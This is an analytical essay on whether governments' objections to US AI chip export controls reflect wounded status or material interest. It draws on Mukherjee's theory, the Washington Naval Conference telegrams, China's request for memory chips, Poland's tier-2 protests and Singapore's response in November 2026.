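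India faced a nuclear threat from China, yet supported non-proliferation as long as negotiations gave it symbolic equality and left open the possibility of joining the nuclear powers. Then the superpowers drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which in effect froze the number of recognised nuclear powers for 25 years. India rejected the treaty and later tested a nuclear weapon despite the consequences, as Mukherjee recounts in *India and the International Order of the Cold War* (2022).

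### How well the method separates the motives

Writing out both sets of predictions makes it harder to explain every outcome by status afterwards. But Mukherjee, like any historian of the period, almost certainly knew that India had rejected the NPT, so this protection is weaker than in an experiment, where nobody knows the result in advance.

The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to. India's rejection of the treaty is weak evidence of a status motive, because a government worried about Chinese bombs had an obvious security reason to keep its options open. Security is a harder explanation for India's earlier support for non-proliferation. But China did not test a bomb until 1964, so India's positions in the 1950s are little guide to how it weighed that threat, and India gave up little by supporting a treaty that did not yet exist.

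The American case has a similar weakness. European states rejected an American proposal on naval warfare, and Britain and France later put its principles into the Declaration of Paris of 1856, along with a ban on privateering, the use of private ships in war. The US refused to sign. Mukherjee thinks signing was in the American interest and attributes the refusal to a feeling of betrayal. But by the same account, private ships were the only realistic way for a country with a small navy to become a big naval power. Giving them up was a material loss, so material interest could also explain the refusal.

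Oh points out that accepting the limits also had material attractions for Japan, since it relied on foreign loans to industrialise. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, who led the Japanese delegation, regarded weapons as useless without industry and trade behind them. The treaty also capped the US navy, which could otherwise have grown faster than Japan's because the American economy was larger. In Oh's account, status plays a leading role, but a state that limits its arms for status and one that does so for economic gain both visibly lose military capability. They differ in whether they get recognition or money and technology in return, and Japan got some of both.

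The timing is a more direct problem for Mukherjee's account because, as Oh notes, Japan was still willing to limit its navy at conferences in 1927 and 1930, years after the immigration law. Shidehara Kijuro, foreign minister for much of that period, was reluctant even to send a formal protest against the law. Oh argues that Japanese leaders abandoned restraint only after the Great Depression discredited their whole approach. Mukherjee can answer that the 1924 law weakened the moderates and that the effect took years to appear. That is plausible, but a prediction that allows any delay is hard to prove wrong, so evidence for it should count for less.

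In a review of Mukherjee's *Ascending Order*, political scientist Steven Ward objects that the theory treats each state as a single rational actor, whereas the chapter on Japan describes militarists gaining ground against moderates at home. Ward also objects that Mukherjee never shows that defiance raises a state's status. Other states may shun the rule-breaker instead. If a government expected that, wanting status would give it a reason to comply, and we could no longer predict from the motive alone that excluded states will rebel.

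Deciding which institutions count as open and fair is also difficult. In the April 2023 interview, Mukherjee listed maritime law among the partly open or fair institutions that China tries to reform. Three months later, in 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Rohan Mukherjee* (2023), he grouped the law of the sea with human rights as areas that deny China equal treatment and whose dominant frameworks China has tried to undermine. Interviews are less precise than books, but the theory predicts a different strategy under each description. A scholar who judged an institution's fairness by how China behaved towards it could never find the theory wrong. Mukherjee also accepts that China's cooperation depends on its material interests, its outside options and how much an issue matters at home, so a scholar would need to check each of these before attributing China's behaviour to status.

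John Oates, in a review with the same title as the book, *Ascending Order* (2023), proposes justice as a separate motive in all three historical cases. India could have objected to the NPT because it thought permanently dividing states into nuclear and non-nuclear was wrong, whichever group India was in. Justice is the third hypothesis in the Bayesian example, the one that took half of the support away from status.

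The theory's scope also limits its use for AI controls. Caroline Dunton notes in another review, *Ascending order* (2022), that Mukherjee studied rising powers and that it remains unclear how the argument would apply to smaller states. The theory may help explain objections from China or India, but it offers no direct prediction for Malaysia or Poland.

### Predictions for five tests

Mukherjee's cases are most persuasive where the material and status accounts predict different things. The same standard applies to AI, so the tests below use situations of that kind. One is *costly refusal*, turning down something useful and being worse off for it. China's discouragement of H20 purchases in 2025 may be an example. Another is an *equal-status offer*, recognition as an equal that brings no added goods, money or military advantage, such as a purely ceremonial co-chair's seat at an AI summit.

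Each prediction assumes a hypothetical government with only one motive. The confounder is the most likely way another cause could produce the result that status predicts.

| Test | Status grievance | Economic interest | Security interest | Equity | Main confounder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compare public statements with private positions | Officials complain about rank in private too | Private talks turn to sales, jobs and compensation | Private talks turn to rivals, inspections and cutoffs | Officials ask in private for one rule for everyone | Officials also posture in front of colleagues and negotiators |
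| Impose a limit that costs little | Protest if it ranks the state low | Little protest | Little protest, unless it exposes the state to a rival | Protest if the rule is inconsistent, even when it favours the state | Fear that the limit will tighten later |
| Offer useful chips after an insult | Refusal, reversed by an apology or better treatment | Purchase, unless refusing helps domestic chipmakers | Purchase, unless the chips create dependence or a spying risk | Purchase if the terms are the same for all | A plan to build a domestic chip industry |
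| Make an equal-status offer | Objection weakens | No change | No change | No change, unless the rule becomes fairer | Hope that recognition will bring material gains later |
| Vary respect and material payoff separately in an experiment | Opposition rises with disrespect at the same payoff | Opposition rises with financial loss at the same level of respect | Opposition rises with danger at the same level of respect | Opposition rises with unfairness at the same rank and payoff | Participants take disrespect as a warning of future losses |

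## Public statements and private positions

### What the wording can show

Officials' public statements are the easiest evidence of a government's motive to collect. On 12 November 2026, four days before the US filed its rule on remote access, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about Northwestern Polytechnical University, which had reportedly bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US restrictions. Mao was not aware of the purchase, but objected to the US "setting up discriminatory lists of various kinds", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Asked the same day about Nvidia and alleged Chinese spying, Mao accused the US of inventing spy stories to excuse a "technology blockade", and called for relations based on respect and on fair and equal treatment, according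 to the business news site 每经网's *外交部：美方应当停止编造所谓的间谍叙事、为实施科技封锁寻找借口* (2026).

Two ministries responded to the new rule on 17 November. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) includes the commerce ministry's statement, and Xinhua reported the foreign ministry's. The table sorts the main phrases from both days by the kind of complaint each most resembles, then lists the other kinds it could be.

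| Phrase or claim | Ministry and date | Closest to | Could also be about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Discriminatory lists" | Foreign, 12 November | Rank | Rules, commerce |
| Relations should rest on respect and fair, equal treatment | Foreign, 12 November | Rank | Rules |
| "Technology blockade" | Foreign, 12 November | Security | Commerce |
| Interference with "normal trade" | Both, 17 November | Commerce | Rules |
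| Damage to "market rules" and the trade order | Commerce, 17 November | Rules | Commerce |
| Departure from earlier US-China understandings | Both, 17 November | Rules | Rank |
| Disruption of global supply chains | Both, 17 November | Commerce | Security |
| "Economic coercion" | Foreign, 17 November | Security | Rank, commerce |
| "Long-arm jurisdiction" | Foreign, 17 November | Rules | Rank |
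| Suppression of China's "high-tech industries" | Foreign, 17 November | Commerce | Rank, security |
| Defence of "sovereignty, security and development interests" | Commerce, 17 November | Security | Rank, commerce |

Between two and seven of these eleven phrases are complaints about rank, depending on how strictly one reads them. "Long-arm jurisdiction", for example, means applying one country's law to conduct in another. An official could object to it because it breaks a rule about who may regulate what, or because it treats China as a country that has to obey American law. "Discriminatory" is just as ambiguous. It can express a feeling of insult, but it is also the trade-law term for treating one country's goods worse than another's.

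Both of the strict reader's phrases date from 12 November. Five days later, after the US had imposed a much larger limit, neither ministry's reported answer mentioned discrimination or respect. This does not necessarily mean that the new rule hurt Chinese interests more than Chinese pride. The question on 12 November was about a university under US restrictions, which invites an answer about lists, and the new rule labelled five other countries, not China, as diversion risks.

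Translation also creates false differences. Both ministries used the same Chinese expression, 横加干涉, for American interference in trade (每经网, *商务部新闻发言人就美商务部发布限制远程获取先进半导体相关措施答记者问*, 2026; 第一财经, *外交部：美国横加干涉中国同其他国家开展正常贸易与科技合作，是典型的经济胁迫*, 2026). Global Times translated it as "arbitrarily interfered" and Xinhua as "wantonly interfered". Anyone who scored the English versions for anger would probably rate the foreign ministry higher, only because of the translation.

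Many of the phrases are also routine. The complaint that the US stretches the concept of national security appears in both statements of 17 November, and the foreign ministry had made it in October about a US ban on government agencies using DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. If officials use a phrase whatever the US has done, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A departure from habit would be stronger evidence. The commerce ministry called American measures "discriminatory" in June and left the word out in November, which might be such a departure. But the ministry had a good reason to choose its words carefully that week.

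### Why a government might misstate its motive

Stanciuc (2026) noted in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that Xi Jinping was about to host Donald Trump at the APEC summit in Shenzhen and that a trade truce was due to end in January. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and asked for talks in the same statement. When a reporter asked on 13 November whether the planned limits would violate the truce, Mao had avoided a yes or no and urged both sides to carry out what their leaders had agreed, according to 钛媒体's *外交部：中方一贯反对滥用出口管制措施，扰乱全球产供链的稳定*. A government that hopes for a deal within days has reason to complain about things a deal could fix.

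At other times a government may benefit from exaggerating an insult, because nobody can verify a claim of humiliation. A negotiator can also press the other side to concede first by claiming that national honour makes compromise impossible.

Public statements are also meant for people at home, and voters or party colleagues may respond better to a complaint that their country has been insulted than to an explanation of processing thresholds. Talk of principle can also make a commercial demand more respectable. "Let Huawei buy better memory" is a request for help with an industrial policy that competes with American companies, while "end discriminatory controls" sounds like something a neutral country could support.

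These are reasons to discount complaints about status, but governments also have reasons to hide status grievances. A state that complains of low rank draws attention to it, may look weak or vain, and gets little sympathy. Malaysia and Germany have no particular interest in where China ranks, but their manufacturers need chips, so a Chinese diplomat looking for allies would talk about global supply chains. Material complaints also have obvious remedies, such as compensation or a licence.

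An observer who automatically discounts every complaint about insult may therefore be correcting in the wrong direction. It would be better to find out what officials say when these audiences aren't listening.

### The private-position test

Secret instructions to negotiators seem ideal for this. The argument for using them goes as follows:

1. In public, a government speaks to foreign negotiators, its own population and other states, all of whom give it reasons to exaggerate or hide injured standing.
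2. Secret instructions go only to its own delegates. The delegates need to know what the government wants and what it would give up, so misleading them is costly.
3. If injured standing is only a public pose, the instructions will not ask delegates to protect it.
4. If the government really feels injured, the instructions will ask them to protect its standing, even at some cost in money or safety.
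5. Therefore, an observer who reads the instructions can tell a pose from a real grievance.

The second premise is weaker than it looks because delegates need to know their government's limits but not necessarily its reasons. A cabinet that tells its ambassador to accept no less than 70% may want 70% for safety or for pride, and the ambassador can carry out the order without knowing which. If everyone in the cabinet already feels the insult, they may not bother to write it down. So the absence of any mention of standing in the instructions is weaker evidence than the third premise implies, and the most useful instructions are those that specify what delegates may trade for what.

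### The Washington Naval Conference

Instructions of this kind survive from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference by proposing a ten-year halt to building capital ships (the largest warships) and a 5:5:3 ratio between the American, British and Japanese fleets. The final treaty allowed the US and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each in the long run, and Japan 315,000, or 60% as much.

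Japan asked for 70%, or 367,500 tons, so the two sides were arguing over 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. The Japanese delegation publicly argued that Japan needed 70% for its safety. Here the test has to work in reverse, by looking for a concern about status behind a material argument.

The military case for 70% was serious. Japanese planners thought that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. At 70%, the American fleet would have been 10/7, or about 1.43 times, as strong as Japan's, slightly below that threshold. At 60%, it would have been 10/6, or about 1.67 times, as strong. According to the online encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the US navy's assessment was much the same, which is why the American delegation insisted on 60%. Since both navies thought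 the difference mattered militarily, the dispute can be explained without appealing to pride.

The Japanese government did not know that an American codebreaking unit, the Black Chamber, was reading its telegrams. The unit's head, Herbert Yardley (1931), published several of them in *The American Black Chamber*. On 28 November 1921 the government told its delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and above all with the US. They were to keep pressing for 70% and fall back to 65% if they had to. If that failed they could accept 60%, but they should then try to get a guarantee that Pacific defences would be reduced or at least stay as they were, and make clear that Japan was agreeing to the ratio on that basis.

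Japan got roughly this last arrangement. It accepted 60%, and Article XIX of the treaty stopped the US from adding to its fortifications in the Philippines and Guam. Britain and Japan accepted similar limits on some of their own islands.

The guarantee suggests that safety mattered a great deal, because a fleet fighting far from a well-defended base can bring less of its strength to bear. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that the lack of bases reduced the American fleet's strength in Japanese waters by one-seventh. Its 10 units would then have counted as about 8.6, and Japan's 6 would have been 70% of that. Limits on bases could make up for a worse ratio in this way, but not for a lower rank, because newspaper readers could still see that Japan had a 3 where Britain and the US had a 5.

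Other parts of the telegram fit a purely military account less well. At 65%, the American fleet would have been 1.54 times as strong as Japan's, already slightly above the planners' threshold. Yet the government was willing to accept 65% without any limit on bases, so perhaps it did not take the threshold very literally. The telegram also included an instruction to make clear why Japan was accepting 60%, although an explanation would not add ships to Japan's fleet. The instruction may have reflected a concern about standing, with the aim of showing that Japan had struck a bargain and had not just given in. Or it may have been a legal precaution, in case the US later fortified its islands anyway.

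Money and relations with the US also help explain why Japan accepted the treaty. According to 1914-1918-online, Admiral Kato, the head of the delegation, overrode vigorous protests from its naval officers by arguing that Japan needed the treaty for both reasons. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, recounts that Prime Minister Takahashi Korekiyo told Japan's parliament the conference would allow lower military spending and leave a small surplus.

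The secret instructions show that a 70% ratio was not Japan's minimum, and they support a security motive. They are less useful for judging status. Mukherjee argues that Japan accepted a lower ratio to keep its place among the "Big Three", and the order to avoid a clash with the other two is consistent with that. But a government that feared an arms race with a much richer country would have given the same order.

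According to the interview with LSE Review of Books, Mukherjee worked from a larger collection of cables than the few Yardley made famous, but did not know Japanese and so relied on the US government's translations. The American translators probably conveyed ratios accurately. They may have been less reliable on whether a word meant honour, prestige or simply a good reputation, and a test for status depends on those words.

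The outcome can also mislead, because the final 60% ratio reflects American information and bargaining as well as what Japan valued. The CIA's *Reader of Gentlemen's Mail* credits the decrypts with helping Hughes extract a favourable ratio. If that is right, Japan might have got 65% from an opponent who could not read its messages. A history thesis, Markle's *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (1985), argues that Hughes mostly used the decrypts to confirm a plan made beforehand.

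Private positions can also differ within a government, so it matters whose we look for. The cabinet in Tokyo was willing to settle, but its naval officers in Washington were furious. The officers may have doubted that limits on bases were enough, or resented the lower number itself. The telegrams from Tokyo recorded the government's decision, but much of the resentment may have been among people who did not write them.

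### The request for memory chips

No comparable archive exists for AI controls. The closest thing is a Financial Times report published in August 2025, during US-China trade talks. Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted the Trump administration to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to a Reuters summary of the report that Dawn carried as *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025).

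High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed close to a processor so that data can move quickly between the two. AI models move huge amounts of data, and without fast memory even a good processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The US restricted exports of this memory to China in 2024. Huawei designs AI processors and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can produce them, but both needed more of this memory than Chinese suppliers could make.

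Chinese officials privately asked the US to ease its controls on memory, according to RBC-Ukraine's *China seeks to ease US export controls on AI chips* (2025), another summary of the same report. The US had just approved licences for Nvidia's H20, but the officials reportedly cared much more about memory because the controls on it held back China's own AI chips. At the time, the Chinese embassy in Washington was publicly calling export controls an "abuse" that violated the rights of Chinese companies.

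This looks like the pattern we would expect from material interest. More H20s would have given Chinese companies more computing power but kept them dependent on Nvidia, while more memory would have helped Huawei replace Nvidia. The request for memory therefore fits both an economic interest in building up an industry and a security interest in surviving the next cutoff. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports that gaps in the controls had given China room to stockpile this memory, as a country worried about a cutoff would do. According to the Washington think tank ICAS (2025), China also made another material request, asking the US to remove a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl, but did not succeed.

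But a government with a strong status grievance would also want memory chips. Suppose 90% of governments driven mainly by material interest would have made the request in China's position, and 60% of those driven mainly by status. The likelihood ratio would be 1.5 in favour of material interest, and an observer who started at even odds would move only to a 60% probability of material interest. Negotiators also tend to request things the other side can grant. A US official can license a shipment of memory chips, but it is much less clear how the official could grant China respect.

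Chinese companies' statements about shortages help answer a different question, whether the controls are binding. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model attributed gaps in the model's knowledge partly to using less computing power in training than the leading American developers. But companies have their own reasons to emphasize a shortage. It makes a good result more impressive and a weak one easier to excuse, and it can support a request for subsidies.

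The behaviour of Chinese companies also suggests that the controls impose a material loss. Stanciuc reports that until the November 2026 rule, they were legally renting Nvidia's best chips by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. They are unlikely to have paid for computing abroad if they could easily get it at home. But their behaviour cannot show how much of the Chinese government's objection comes from this loss.

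### How far to trust leaks and private talk

Pakistani, American and Ukrainian outlets reported the memory request within a day, but all of them were summarising one Financial Times article with unnamed sources, so they should count as a single piece of evidence. The summaries also differ on how private the request was. Reuters wrote that Chinese officials spoke to experts in Washington, while RBC-Ukraine wrote that Chinese negotiators raised the subject repeatedly in talks with the US Treasury secretary. Officials who speak to think-tank experts may well expect them to pass the message on, so that conversation could have been another form of public statement.

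Whoever passed the story on had motives too. One insider told the Financial Times that relaxing the controls "would be a gift to Huawei and SMIC", according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). That sounds like someone who opposes relaxing them, and who would have good reason to leak a request for memory chips, which would alarm Congress, but little reason to leak complaints about disrespect. The report is therefore decent evidence that China asked for memory chips, but almost no evidence that it didn't also complain about its treatment.

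The 1921 telegrams are much more trustworthy than the evidence on the 2025 talks, even though Yardley was not a neutral source. He wrote the book for money after the government closed the codebreaking unit, and an army reviewer in 1931 thought it exaggerated his role but got the basic facts right, as Markle reports. Historians have since been able to check the book against the government's copies of the decrypts. Nobody outside the two governments can yet check accounts of the 2025 talks against official records.

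Even genuine private documents are written for an audience. Kato had to win over angry naval officers, and appeals to finance and relations with the US were more likely to persuade them than an admission that Japan would have to accept a lower rank. An officer who hated the lower rank would likewise have found it more professional to argue about tonnage. Both would leave a record full of material arguments, whatever they felt about rank. Officials also write to protect themselves from blame if a negotiation fails. And since Yardley's book, any government sending a secret telegram has had reason to consider that others might read it.

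Diplomats can exaggerate a status grievance in private too. Roosevelt suspected Ambassador Matsudaira of doing so when he remarked on the immigration law before the naval talks of 1934–36. Laboratory studies can test whether people reject insulting offers when nobody else will find out, but diplomats never have that much privacy, because even in private they are talking to each other.

A recorded trade-off is better evidence than any private remark. If the minutes of the 2025 talks eventually showed Chinese negotiators offering to drop the memory request in return for an end to "discriminatory lists", with the limits on chips unchanged, the offer would be hard to explain by material interest. The talk of discrimination would look much more like a pose if the minutes showed them offering to accept the lists in return for memory.

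## Protests against limits that cost little

Governments can keep their negotiating records closed for decades, but anyone can compare a limit with what a country was buying when the limit arrived. If the country would have stayed below the limit anyway, it loses no chips, and a protest by its government needs some other explanation. In steps:

1. A slack limit, meaning one that is not binding, causes no present material loss.
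2. A government that cares only about present material loss has no reason to protest against a limit that causes none.
3. Therefore, a government that protests against a slack limit is objecting to something other than present material loss.

"Something other" also covers losses the government expects later, a bad procedure, an unfair rule and habit, so an observer has to rule these out before attributing the protest to status. Poland in January 2025 is a good test case because its demand was far below its cap and its politicians were angry.

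### Poland's cap and Poland's chips

As a tier-2 country, Poland had a basic cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents. It had about 5,000 advanced chips at the time, mainly in universities and research centres, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) analysis *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025). The institute expected no noticeable effects on Poland in the short term.

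Poland had more room than a comparison of 5,000 with 50,000 suggests, because the 5,000 chips were everything the country had accumulated, while the 50,000 were an allowance for new purchases. To use up that allowance by the end of 2027, Poland would have had to multiply its stock by 11 in three years, or by about 2.2 every year. An agreement with the US on technology security could also have doubled the cap.

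Poland's plans were ambitious, but it is not clear that they would have reached the cap either. The week before the announcement, digital affairs minister Krzysztof Gawkowski told parliament that Poland would become a European leader in building "AI factories". Notes from Poland reports that he also promised 4.5 billion zloty (roughly $1.1 billion) for an AI fund that year. At the $25,000 per H100 that CSIS estimated, this would have bought about 44,000 chips if the government had spent all of it on chips. But much of the money was EU funding that Poland was going to spend anyway, and not all of it was for AI.

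Polish officials knew that Poland was far below the cap. Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, told Polish radio that Poland was using less than 10% of the cap, and that the cap would not halt the development of Polish AI that year or the next.

### What Poles objected to

*Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) collects Polish reactions in its authors' own English translations. The table sorts these reactions and others that Notes from Poland reported.

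| Speaker | Complaint | Closest to | Could also be about |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| President Andrzej Duda | The US put Poland in a "second basket", outside its most trusted allies, and this will harm Poland | Rank | Future capability |
| Krzysztof Gawkowski, deputy prime minister and digital affairs minister | The decision is "incomprehensible and unmeritorious", and the US should treat EU countries equally | Procedure | Rank, equity |
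| Digital affairs ministry | The US gave no substantive reason and did not consult at any stage | Procedure | Rank |
| Dariusz Standerski | The next administration may redraw a map meant to last until 2027, which makes public purchasing hard to plan | Planning uncertainty | Future capability |
| Dariusz Standerski | The limit is a long-term problem for Polish AI | Future capability | Planning uncertainty |
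| Krzysztof Paszyk, development and technology minister | European allies and companies become "collateral damage" in a contest with China | Commercial loss | Rank |
| Piotr Sankowski, computer scientist at the University of Warsaw | Tier-2 countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence" | Future capability | Rank |
| Piotr Sankowski | It is hard to understand how Poland ended up in the second category | Rank | Procedure |
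| Jarosław Królewski, founder of the AI company Synerise | Calling a faithful ally second-tier may be "the greatest allied betrayal since World War II" | Rank | Commercial loss |

Duda's complaint is the best evidence of a status grievance here, though it is mostly about which group of allies Poland belongs to rather than its standing. Królewski's is more extreme but less informative. As the founder of an AI company, he may want chips and has reason to present a business problem as a national insult.

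Gawkowski's "unmeritorious" probably translates *niemerytoryczna*, which describes a decision that does not rest on the substance of the matter. If so, he was complaining about procedure, although the English word sounds like a claim that Poland deserved a better place. The ministry's objection to the lack of consultation is harder to classify. If American officials had consulted Germany and Japan but not Poland, the omission would have been a sign of lower rank. If they consulted none of their allies, Poland received the same treatment as those in tier 1.

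The complaints also roughly match the speakers' jobs. A president deals with alliances, a deputy digital minister worries about buying computers, and a computer scientist wants to train models. The number of complaints of each kind may depend on whom journalists asked, so it is a poor measure of what mattered most to the Polish government.

Small Wars Journal argues that a disagreement about defence is unlikely to explain Poland's anger, because Poland was the largest buyer of American arms among US allies and had ordered 32 F-35 fighter jets. The article instead blames the way Washington communicated the tiers. But Poland may also have wanted more computing power in 2028, even if it agreed with the US about Russia and China.

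### How a slack cap can still cost something

Poland's cap might have begun to restrict its purchases within three years, so it may not have been harmless, as the argument assumes, just because it had no effect at first. If Poland had doubled its stock of chips every year, it would have bought 35,000 by the end of 2027 and stayed under the cap. If it had tripled its stock every year, it would have bought 40,000 by the end of 2026 and reached the cap early in 2027. Standerski forecast no trouble for two years and a problem afterwards, which is what we would expect from an official who anticipated the faster growth.

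PISM thought 50,000 chips would probably be enough to train an effective generative model, but not enough for private companies in tier-2 countries to create leading models in the long term. Davies, in *What impact will the US' new AI chip export restrictions have*, notes that Microsoft alone reportedly bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100, in 2024. Poland's basic three-year allowance was about a tenth of that.

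Even an unlikely future loss can justify a protest today, because a minister's complaint costs almost nothing. If, to use invented figures, there was a 10% chance that the cap would stop an investor from building a €5 billion data centre in Poland by 2027, the expected loss would be €500 million. That is more than twice the €235 million that the government had announced for AI two months earlier.

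It also made sense to complain early. Most of the rule would not apply for 120 days, and a new American president was about to take office. PISM advised Poland to negotiate during this period and suggested that the EU's tier-2 members work together to get into tier 1. Since tier 1 had no cap, a government that wanted only chips would have had good reason to follow this advice and complain about its tier. This is probably the biggest problem with using Poland as evidence of status grievance, because the tier that ranked the country also determined its future supply of chips.

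However, Poland could already have got more chips under the rule without changing tier, through either the agreement that would have doubled its cap or the authorisation that could have given a single company about 320,000. If future supply had been the only concern, we would expect officials to talk about how to qualify, but the statements in the table are mostly about the classification and how the US arrived at it. Still, both routes came with American conditions, and officials might reasonably have tried to get the limit removed before negotiating exceptions.

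A slack cap can also cause problems before anyone reaches it. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that a company planning a large purchase could not be sure any quota would remain when it completed the deal. Companies would therefore probably apply before their orders were final, to secure quota. If enough of them did so, a country could run out of quota on paper while most of the chips it was allowed were still unbought. For Poland, with 90% of the cap to spare, this was a distant risk, but a bank making a fifteen-year loan might still have asked about it.

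PISM also expected the rule to discourage leading companies in tier-1 countries from building data centres in tier 2. This would have been hard to check from investment figures. Intel, for instance, had already suspended its plan for a Polish chip plant in September 2024, so an observer who saw less investment in 2025 could easily have blamed the tiers for a decision made before they were introduced.

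The last burden falls on the EU as a whole. The rule put ten of its members in tier 1 and seventeen in tier 2, but goods move between them without customs checks. Davies gives the example of a buyer in tier 1 Germany who wants to take chips to tier 2 Austria. It was unclear whether someone in Austria would then need an American licence. A government could object to this split because it damages the single market, even if it has no plans to buy chips and does not care about its rank.

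This test can practically rule out present loss as a government's main motive, but it barely separates a status grievance from worry about future access. Suppose that 10% of governments that cared only about present losses would have protested as Poland did, along with 80% of those worried about future access and 90% of those with a status grievance. An observer who started out thinking these three motives equally likely would, after the protest, put them at about 6%, 44% and 50%.

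### Other Europeans

Comparing Poland with Portugal might help, because the cap was probably slack for both. Antonia Hmaidi, an analyst at the Mercator Institute for China Studies, told Davies that Portugal would not buy big data centres yet but might in five years. If a slack cap and a low tier were enough to provoke a protest, the Portuguese government should have been about as angry as the Polish government.

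However, tier 2 included all thirteen countries that had joined the EU since 2004 but only four of the fourteen older members: Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. A Pole could therefore see the list as a judgement that the eastern half of the EU was less trustworthy, while a Portuguese reader had less reason to see it that way. PISM reports that several newer members criticised the split. This fits a grievance about membership, but newer members might also have cared more about future access to chips if, like Poland, they planned to build up an AI industry.

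Switzerland would have been a cleaner comparison, since it belongs to neither the EU nor NATO. A Swiss minister could not have said that the US was dividing the single market or leaving a NATO ally off the allies' list, so a Swiss protest would have had fewer possible explanations. PISM calls the exclusion of Switzerland questionable, and Davies discusses Portugal by citing Hmaidi's forecast, but neither quotes a Swiss or Portuguese official. Either government may have complained privately, so a lack of public anger would be weak evidence that it didn't mind.

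The European Commission objected even though the rule did not assign it a tier. Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were "concerned" and argued that unlimited sales to the whole EU would serve American economic and security interests. They called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". An institution can therefore protest without having lost a place in the ranking, if only because protecting the single market is part of its job. Some of the Polish reaction could have had the same source.

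Yet the Commission might have had a status grievance of its own. By sorting EU members one by one, the US treated the EU as less than a single economic power, and "not a security risk" is a reply to an insult as well as to a policy. A protest from a tier 1 government, such as Germany's, would be a better check. Germany kept its access to chips and its rank, so if it had pressed for Poland's promotion, the most likely reasons would have been fairness or the single market. Davies and PISM don't report such a protest from any tier 1 government. Davies mentions that the Dutch economy minister was calling for a "coalition of the willing" to strengthen domestic chip industries, but a government could want that whatever tier its neighbours were in.

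### Singapore in November 2026

Singapore faced nearly the opposite situation, with large commercial stakes, in November 2026, when the US put it on the list of five diversion risks and began requiring licences for advanced chips sent there. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, estimates that 32% of live data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia had Chinese owners or tenants, and up to 63% if every unknown tenant was Chinese. Southeast Asian banks had provided about $15 billion (31%) of the $48 billion in syndicated loans for the region's data centres since 2023. Garcia Herrero expected banks in Singapore and Malaysia to be among those hurt. The Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao cited a Financial Times report of 26 November that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to pause server deliveries to all four countries. Deputy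 Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong replied the next day that Singapore had not confirmed this and was asking companies how the limits affected them.

Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue exaggerates the stakes. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) cites 2025 statistics showing that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Sellers recorded the other sales in Singapore but sent the chips elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong thought the country could manage the effect on this trade, and was more concerned about chips for companies and data centres in Singapore.

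Singapore had more to lose immediately than Poland did, but it responded much more calmly. In a joint statement released within hours, two ministries said they were studying the rule "carefully", talking to affected companies and exploring "trusted access for Singapore companies" with the US (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). They did not call the rule discriminatory or ask the US to withdraw the label. Wong then offered to help the US check chips in Singapore. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, suggested looking at the whole relationship with the US and "not just one part of it, at one point in time" (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*).

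The ministries did defend Singapore's reputation. They described the country as a trusted international business hub with a strong rule of law, and added: "We take our international reputation seriously". Singapore has an economic interest in that reputation, although the wording alone would count as a concern with how others regard the country. Banks, shipping companies and AI developers set up there partly because they expect clean paperwork and reliable courts, and experts warned that the new limits could bring reputational risks, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026). Teo told a conference in San Francisco that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still expanding in Singapore. Defending the country's reputation to that audience was also a way to attract business.

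A purely economic motive can therefore explain why Singapore cared about the label, but so can a status motive, and the government would probably have written the same sentence in either case. To tell the two motives apart, we would need to know whether the government would still defend its reputation if no customer had heard of the American list.

### What tone can show

Poland lost little immediately and protested loudly, while Singapore stood to lose more and was polite. Tone is clearly a bad measure of material loss. The two governments also faced very different consequences for sounding angry, so the difference in tone doesn't necessarily show that Poland had a status grievance and Singapore didn't.

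Polish officials were criticising an administration with about a week left in office. It had little time to retaliate, and a loud complaint might persuade the next one to change the rule. Singapore was dealing with an administration that had more than two years left and whose officials would decide on licences for Singaporean buyers. Governments that tolerated evasion also risked import restrictions under the rule, so a furious response could have looked like a defence of smugglers.

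Singapore's position was more awkward than Poland's, because Poland had no scandal like the one over Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed allegedly channelled more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms, which the company denies. Thailand's vice minister for commerce also responded mildly, telling CNBC that the country was "prepared" for the rule and did not want to become a transshipment hub. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry for its views. Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia all faced the same threat, which is a more likely explanation for their restraint than that each happened not to care about rank.

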